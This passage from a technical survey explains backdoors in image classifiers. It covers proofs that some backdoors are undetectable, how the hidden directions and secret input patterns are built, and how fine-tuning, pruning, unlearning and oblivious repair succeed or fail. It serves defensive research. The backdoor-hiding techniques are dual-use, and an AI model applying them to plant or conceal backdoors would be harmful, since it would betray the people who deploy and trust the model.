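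The two models don't agree on every picture, either. In the experiments, they gave the same label to between 97.2% and almost 100% of test pictures. The proof requires the margin to be at least twice the disturbance, which held for only 77% to 88% of pictures on the small convolutional networks. The researchers note that this condition allows for the worst possible noise, while random noise usually does much less harm.

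### Original weights and training records

A buyer who can get the original weights from a trusted source can compare them with the downloaded weights and reject the download if the two differ, without having to decide whether the change is a backdoor.

The theorem covers a tester who knows the original weights but has to accept harmless changes to them. Subtracting those weights from the model's current ones leaves either noise alone or noise with a hidden direction, so the tester again faces the sparse PCA problem. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that knowing the original weights gives the tester no advantage.

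This conclusion depends on the hidden component being small enough. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the noise added to each set of weights has an expected squared length of $512\tau^2$, while the hidden component's is at least $9{,}200\tau^2$, about 18 times as much. After subtraction, most of the ten differences should lie almost exactly along one line, which a standard calculation would find quickly. Choudhary and colleagues used such a calculation to recover the hidden direction when they checked their other assumptions, although they had the advantage of subtracting the noise exactly.

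A reproducible training record can help reveal tampering when no trusted copy of the network exists. Choudhary and colleagues' attack alters a network after honest training, so a buyer who repeated the training from the record would get different weights from those supplied. The comparison would have to allow for small rounding differences between processors.

The record also has to cover the random numbers, because the random-feature backdoors are hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as one server is honest. The trainer would have to do considerably more work than for ordinary training. None of this helps a buyer who relies on the trainer's expertise as well as the trainer's computers, because the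 buyer then has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

### If the hard problems turn out to be easy

The assumptions behind these backdoors differ in strength. For the signature construction, a tester's advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, while for the attack on pre-trained networks, the proof shows only that the advantage goes to zero, not how fast. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms for sparse PCA, though not efficient in the formal sense, are fast enough to rule out a guarantee as strong as the one for signatures.

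Established cryptography can fail too. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If an attacker's signature scheme turned out to be forgeable, a tester with the model's weights could expose the backdoor by making a picture that triggers it. The announced weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, so an attacker could choose a signature scheme from those.

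Bogdanov and colleagues showed that the undetectability part of the argument needs no hardness assumption. They consider networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random table of numbers $A$ to produce a much shorter list. The trainer picks a secret pattern $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero, so adding $z$ to a picture hardly changes what the later layers receive.

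An honestly drawn table very probably has patterns like this too, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would learn little from finding one, because honest tables normally have them. The distributions of honest and tampered tables are so similar that the best possible test can distinguish them with an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ and $m$ are the lengths of the list before and after the first layer.

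The hardness assumption is still necessary to keep other people from finding such patterns. Unlike the other backdoors in this section, this one lets the trainer make two different inputs look almost identical to the network, which doesn't by itself make the network output a class of the attacker's choice.

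## Removing a backdoor without knowing its condition

An owner who suspects that a model has a backdoor but can't find the trigger can still try to repair the model. If a repair did no harm to clean models, the owner could apply it to every model and wouldn't need a detector. Most repairs change the model's weights, while others alter the input images instead. All of them depend on assumptions about how the backdoor works.

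### The usual repairs

Fine-tuning means training the model further on clean, correctly labelled pictures, in the hope that it loses the backdoor along the way. Take the weight $w_{ji}$ that links neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. One training step changes it by

$$\Delta w_{ji}=-\alpha\,e_j\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $e_j$ measures how much the input to neuron $j$ affects the error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If neuron $i$ responds only to the trigger, $a_i$ is zero on every clean picture and the weight stays as it was. If the model already classifies the clean pictures correctly, $e_j$ is small as well, so even the neurons that do respond hardly change. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a backdoor almost untouched.

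Two TrojAI teams tried to remove backdoors without knowing their conditions by damaging the model first. Reese and colleagues describe SEAM, which trains the model on randomly labelled pictures until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. ETF-FT overwrites the last layer with a fixed, symmetric set of weights and fine-tunes the other layers on clean pictures.

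Pruning tries to repair a model by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures. This relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, but an attacker who controls training can make it share neurons with the normal task. Tian and colleagues also built models whose backdoor appeared only after pruning, although they used ordinary compression tools, which choose what to remove differently from this repair method.

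A defender who has recovered the trigger can paste it onto clean pictures, keep the correct labels and retrain the model on them, which is called unlearning. If the trigger is class-specific, the pictures have to include the source class, because the trigger already has no effect on the other classes.

Other methods work on the incoming pictures. A TrojAI team at Boston University blurred them or filtered out fine detail, assuming that triggers are fine-grained patterns. This should do little against a sepia filter or a large plain square. A system can also reject suspicious pictures. One test switches off random neurons several times and flags a picture if the model's confidence changes less than it would for a clean one. Both approaches leave the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without these defenses also copies a working backdoor.

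### One backdoor, many triggers

A defender who recovers the real trigger may still remove only the model's response to that trigger. In a March 2026 study, Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a weakness in the network's internal features, and that many different changes to a picture can exploit it.

They start with the features $h(x)$ that enter the last layer. They average these over many correctly classified pictures, with and without the trigger, and define the backdoor direction as

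$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

If the last layer scores the target class by $w_t\cdot h(x)$, moving the features a distance $s$ along $d$ raises that score by $s\,(w_t\cdot d)$. The researchers found that $w_t\cdot d$ is large in a backdoored model. They moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures along $d$ without changing the pixels. When the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, the average probability of the target class had risen from about 7% to about 90%. At the full distance, it was nearly 100%.

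The last layer responds to this shift whichever pixels caused it. For a small change $\delta$ to the picture, the shift along $d$ is roughly $r\cdot\delta$, where $r$ lists how much each pixel value affects the shift. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so $r\cdot\delta=s$ is one equation with 3,072 unknowns and has a vast number of solutions. The original trigger is one way to produce the shift, and someone with the weights can calculate others, which Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers.

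Unlearning can disable the original trigger but leave other patterns that activate the same backdoor. Suppose the original trigger is a square that shifts the features by 5 along a direction $d$, and the target class's weight vector $w_t$ satisfies $w_t\cdot d=2$. The square then adds 10 to the target's score. Retraining might change the earlier layers so that the square shifts the features by only 0.5 and adds 1. The square no longer works, but $w_t\cdot d$ is still 2, so any other pattern that shifts the features by 5 along $d$ still adds 10.

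The researchers describe the existence of alternative triggers as a theoretical result. Their argument assumes that the trigger moves most pictures in roughly the same direction, $d$, which is reasonable for the four backdoors they tested. A class-specific trigger would move only pictures from its source class that way, so averaging over all classes would give a less accurate direction. The defender or attacker would have to calculate $d$ using only pictures from the source class.

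### What the experiments measured

To find alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues start from a clean picture and adjust its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximise

$$\log p_t(x')+\beta\,h(x')\cdot d$$

The first term raises the probability of the target class, and the second moves the features along the backdoor direction. The search needs the model's weights and the original trigger, which is used to calculate $d$. It produces a different change for each picture, so it doesn't give the attacker a single sticker that works on all of them.

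They planted four kinds of backdoor: the BadNets square, a faint blended image (Blend), a slight warping of the picture (WaNet) and a trigger that a second network generates for each picture (Input-Aware). Then they applied two repairs. NAD fine-tunes the model to attend to the same parts of a picture as a clean "teacher" network. BAN disturbs the neurons during fine-tuning, because disturbed backdoor neurons tend to push the answer towards the target class. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

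| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Seven of these eight repairs look complete by the usual measure. The alternative triggers still worked 63% to 87% of the time, which is high but below the "over 90%" in the paper's introduction. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the search could change each pixel value, with a default of 8 out of 255 in one place and 32 in another.

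Unlearning the original trigger brought its success rate close to chance in most cases, though not for Input-Aware. Alternative triggers often stayed highly effective. The researchers then tried unlearning the alternative triggers. Afterward, on the same network and dataset, a new search limited to changes of 8 succeeded at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. For Input-Aware, it succeeded 10% of the time with that limit and 74% with a limit of 32.

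These numbers are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they appear, because the study doesn't report the same search on models that never had one. Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to adversarial examples, even when changes are limited to 8, as Tan and colleagues showed by attacking an untampered ResNet50. Before any repair, Abad and colleagues' plain search for the target class, with no second term, succeeded 98% of the time against the BadNets model at that limit.

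They answer that the second term makes the search use the backdoor, since it forces the features to move along $d$. But $w_t\cdot d$ is large, so any change that raises the target's score is likely to move the features partly along $d$ even without this term. The plain search also lined up with the backdoor direction, and they take this as a sign that both searches reach the backdoor. The result could equally mean that the measure doesn't distinguish a backdoor from ordinary weakness. Running the search on clean models that had gone through the same repair would help settle this.

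### Dormant backdoors

Earlier work did include clean models in the comparison. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the neurons most involved in the backdoor before and after repair. Let $S_D$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models' responses to pictures with the trigger, and $S_C$ the similarity between a clean model's responses and the backdoored model's. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" averages

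$$\frac{S_D-S_C}{1-S_C}$$

over the layers. It is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. If $S_C$ is 0.4 and $S_D$ is 0.85, for example, the coefficient is 0.75. Across several attacks and repairs, it stayed high even when the original trigger's success rate had dropped almost to zero.

A high coefficient doesn't prove that the backdoor is usable. The repaired model started from the backdoored model's weights and the clean one didn't, so some of the similarity may reflect this shared origin. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried to reactivate the backdoor by searching for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on many pictures. A single change is closer to a practical attack than a separate one for each picture. The researchers report that the attack worked against existing repairs, including when the attacker could only query the repaired model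 or had to develop the change on models the attacker had repaired.

Some repairs resist reactivation better than others. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests three repairs on traffic signs against an attacker who can query the repaired model without limit and see its probabilities. The paper's own pruning method kept the reactivated trigger's success rate below 50% in half the scenarios. Another method, SAU, was somewhat better at preventing the attacker's chosen answer, but the altered pictures still caused about as many mistakes overall.

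### How TrojAI scored repairs

TrojAI added repair to the programme in its second phase. The evaluators gave each team's program a model, and sometimes a few example pictures, then ran the repaired model on clean pictures and on pictures with the trigger. They combined the results in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

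A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85.5% scores $0.947\times0.95\approx0.90$. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score reflects only the accuracy that the repair preserves.

The June 2024 image-classification round shows how much a crude repair can harm a classifier. Reese and colleagues compare simple weight pruning with two versions of PSMA, a method from SRI.

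| Method | Remaining attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting features | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The comparison doesn't list accuracy before repair. If the best method didn't raise accuracy, pruning lowered it by at least 25 percentage points in the backdoored models and at least 47 in the clean ones. An owner who pruned every download as a precaution would ruin many good models. Elsewhere, the final report gives the best method's fidelity as 0.94, but this doesn't change the ranking.

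PSMA adds a second network that compares the model's internal response to a new picture with its responses to 300 reference pictures. The second network then either rejects the picture or replaces the response with a corrected one. The SRI team trained it on the published models from the September 2022 round, using examples with and without triggers. The method may therefore do worse on triggers unlike the ones it was trained on.

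The choice of reference pictures also affects the results. In tests on the September 2022 models, the correcting version left backdoored models with an attack success rate of 18% and a clean accuracy of 97%. With reference pictures from a different domain, the attack success rate was 29% and accuracy fell to 90%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The programme's methods reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains, and nobody has yet solved how to remove a backdoor without harming normal performance. They add that most repairs rely on rules of thumb that a new attack can break. Fidelity can't show whether a backdoor remains, because it counts only successes of the trigger that the evaluators planted, so a model could score 1 and still have an alternative trigger that works on every picture.

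### Testing a repair when the trigger is unknown

A low success rate on a known trigger is weak evidence that a repair has worked, even for that trigger. Suppose that after a repair, the trigger still works 98% of the time on one of 43 source classes and never works on the others. If the classes are equally common, the average success rate is only $0.98/43\approx2.3\%$, which looks like a good result. The tester therefore has to measure each class separately. Even if the trigger fails in all 30 attempts on a class, its true success rate there could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

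A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure even this much, but can plant backdoors in other models of the same design and test the repair method on those. Some of these backdoors should have conditions, such as a source class or an attribute like colour, and whoever carries out the repair shouldn't know the triggers. The tester then tries the original triggers and slightly altered versions of them, and searches for alternatives. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls a repaired model's resistance to such attempts "post-purification robustness". It proposes measuring this by tuning the model further and by using an attack that needs only queries. The tuning test is relevant to owners who adapt a repaired model to a new task.

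These tests show how well the method works on the planted backdoors. For the suspect model, the defender can search for small changes that push pictures into each class in turn, before and after the repair, and do the same on clean models that have had the same repair. The plain search is enough, since it doesn't need $d$. Suppose it reaches "speed limit" for 80% of pictures on the repaired model. If it also succeeds for 78% on the clean models, there is no sign of a backdoor. If it succeeds for only 30% on them, the repair has probably left part of the backdoor in place.

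The pixel limit has to be small enough that the search often fails on clean models, because at a limit of 32 out of 255 the search may succeed on nearly any model. Searching for one pattern that works on many pictures is also worthwhile, since an attacker's trigger usually has to do the same. Abad and colleagues say that such a universal alternative trigger would be the strongest evidence for their theory, but they haven't yet built one. Searching each pair of source and target classes would cover class-specific backdoors, but it would be slow for the same reason that pairwise trigger inversion is.

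A model that passes all these tests could still have a backdoor whose condition the tester never thought of. The owner should also repeat the accuracy test for each class separately, in case the repair has reduced accuracy on a rare class.

### Fine-tuning a backdoor that nobody can detect

The proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors don't show that those backdoors are hard to remove. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned models containing their own backdoor, which hides a sparse direction in the weights of the last layers. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate by amounts that varied across combinations of network and dataset, and they judge it too unreliable to use as the only defence.

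The formula for a training step may explain the inconsistency, because fine-tuning can change the weights along the hidden direction only if clean pictures have features along it. In some of their networks the backdoor noticeably lowered clean accuracy, so clean pictures must have interacted with it, and fine-tuning would have had an error to correct. In others, such as the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed, so fine-tuning would have had little to correct. Their published summary doesn't test this explanation.

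Choudhary and colleagues draw the lesson that researchers should work on repairs that don't depend on finding the backdoor first.

### Repair without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a backdoor can be removed without knowing its condition for some kinds of function. To find the answer for a given input, the method runs the model on other, randomly chosen inputs and computes the answer from the outputs, without examining the weights.

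Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks for

$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

With $n=100$, $x=37$, $y=45$ and $u=80$, the two brackets are 17 and 65, which add up to the correct answer, 82. The calculation uses $P$ three times, so all three results are right with probability about $0.85^3\approx0.61$. If $n$ is large, the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer, without having to find out which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

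For a model that should calculate a linear function of $n$ inputs, the method picks two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, $x^*$. It evaluates the model at both points, extrapolates linearly to $x^*$, repeats this many times and takes the median of the results. The attacker may have chosen $x^*$, but each random point on its own is distributed like ordinary data, so a model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary data will usually be accurate at both points.

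This differs from randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples that takes a vote among the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker who plants a backdoor can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of $x^*$, so that the model is wrong on every copy. The attacker cannot corrupt the answers on most ordinary data without making the model visibly inaccurate.

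The guarantee covers any backdoor, including an undetectable one, and every alternative trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about the supplied model except that it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample. Their security assumptions concern the task instead:

| Task | Assumption about the inputs | What the repair delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels close to a linear function | Uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region | A safe answer for one input at a time |
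| Labels close to a polynomial | The same | The same, with a much larger possible error |
| Labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function | Uniformly distributed lists of +1s and −1s | A complete clean model |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of products of inputs in which every nonzero weight is substantial. Shallow decision trees are one example. For these functions, the method queries the supplied model to find which products matter, then re-estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled data, so the attacker has no influence on the final weights.

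Ordinary image classification is far from all three. Photographs aren't uniformly distributed. A list of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static, which has no correct class for the model to learn. There is also no known reason why "stop sign" should be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels.

Even if the assumptions held, the possible error would be a problem. In the basic linear method, the model's error on ordinary inputs has to be $20n$ times smaller than the error the user will accept at $x^*$, or about 61,000 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 picture. For a polynomial of degree 2, the factor in the proof is almost four trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues have a better linear method for labels with harmless random noise, but they show that in a closely related version of the polynomial problem, the error must grow steeply with the degree.

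Repair has to rely on some structure in the task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct labels follow no pattern, answers at other inputs give no information about the correct label at $x^*$, and repair takes no less work than training a new model from scratch. Images have a great deal of structure, but nobody has yet described it in a form that lets a user calculate the class of one photograph from the classes of random others. Goldwasser and colleagues list finding broader, more realistic kinds of structure as a main open problem, along with developing methods that use the model's weights as well as its answers.
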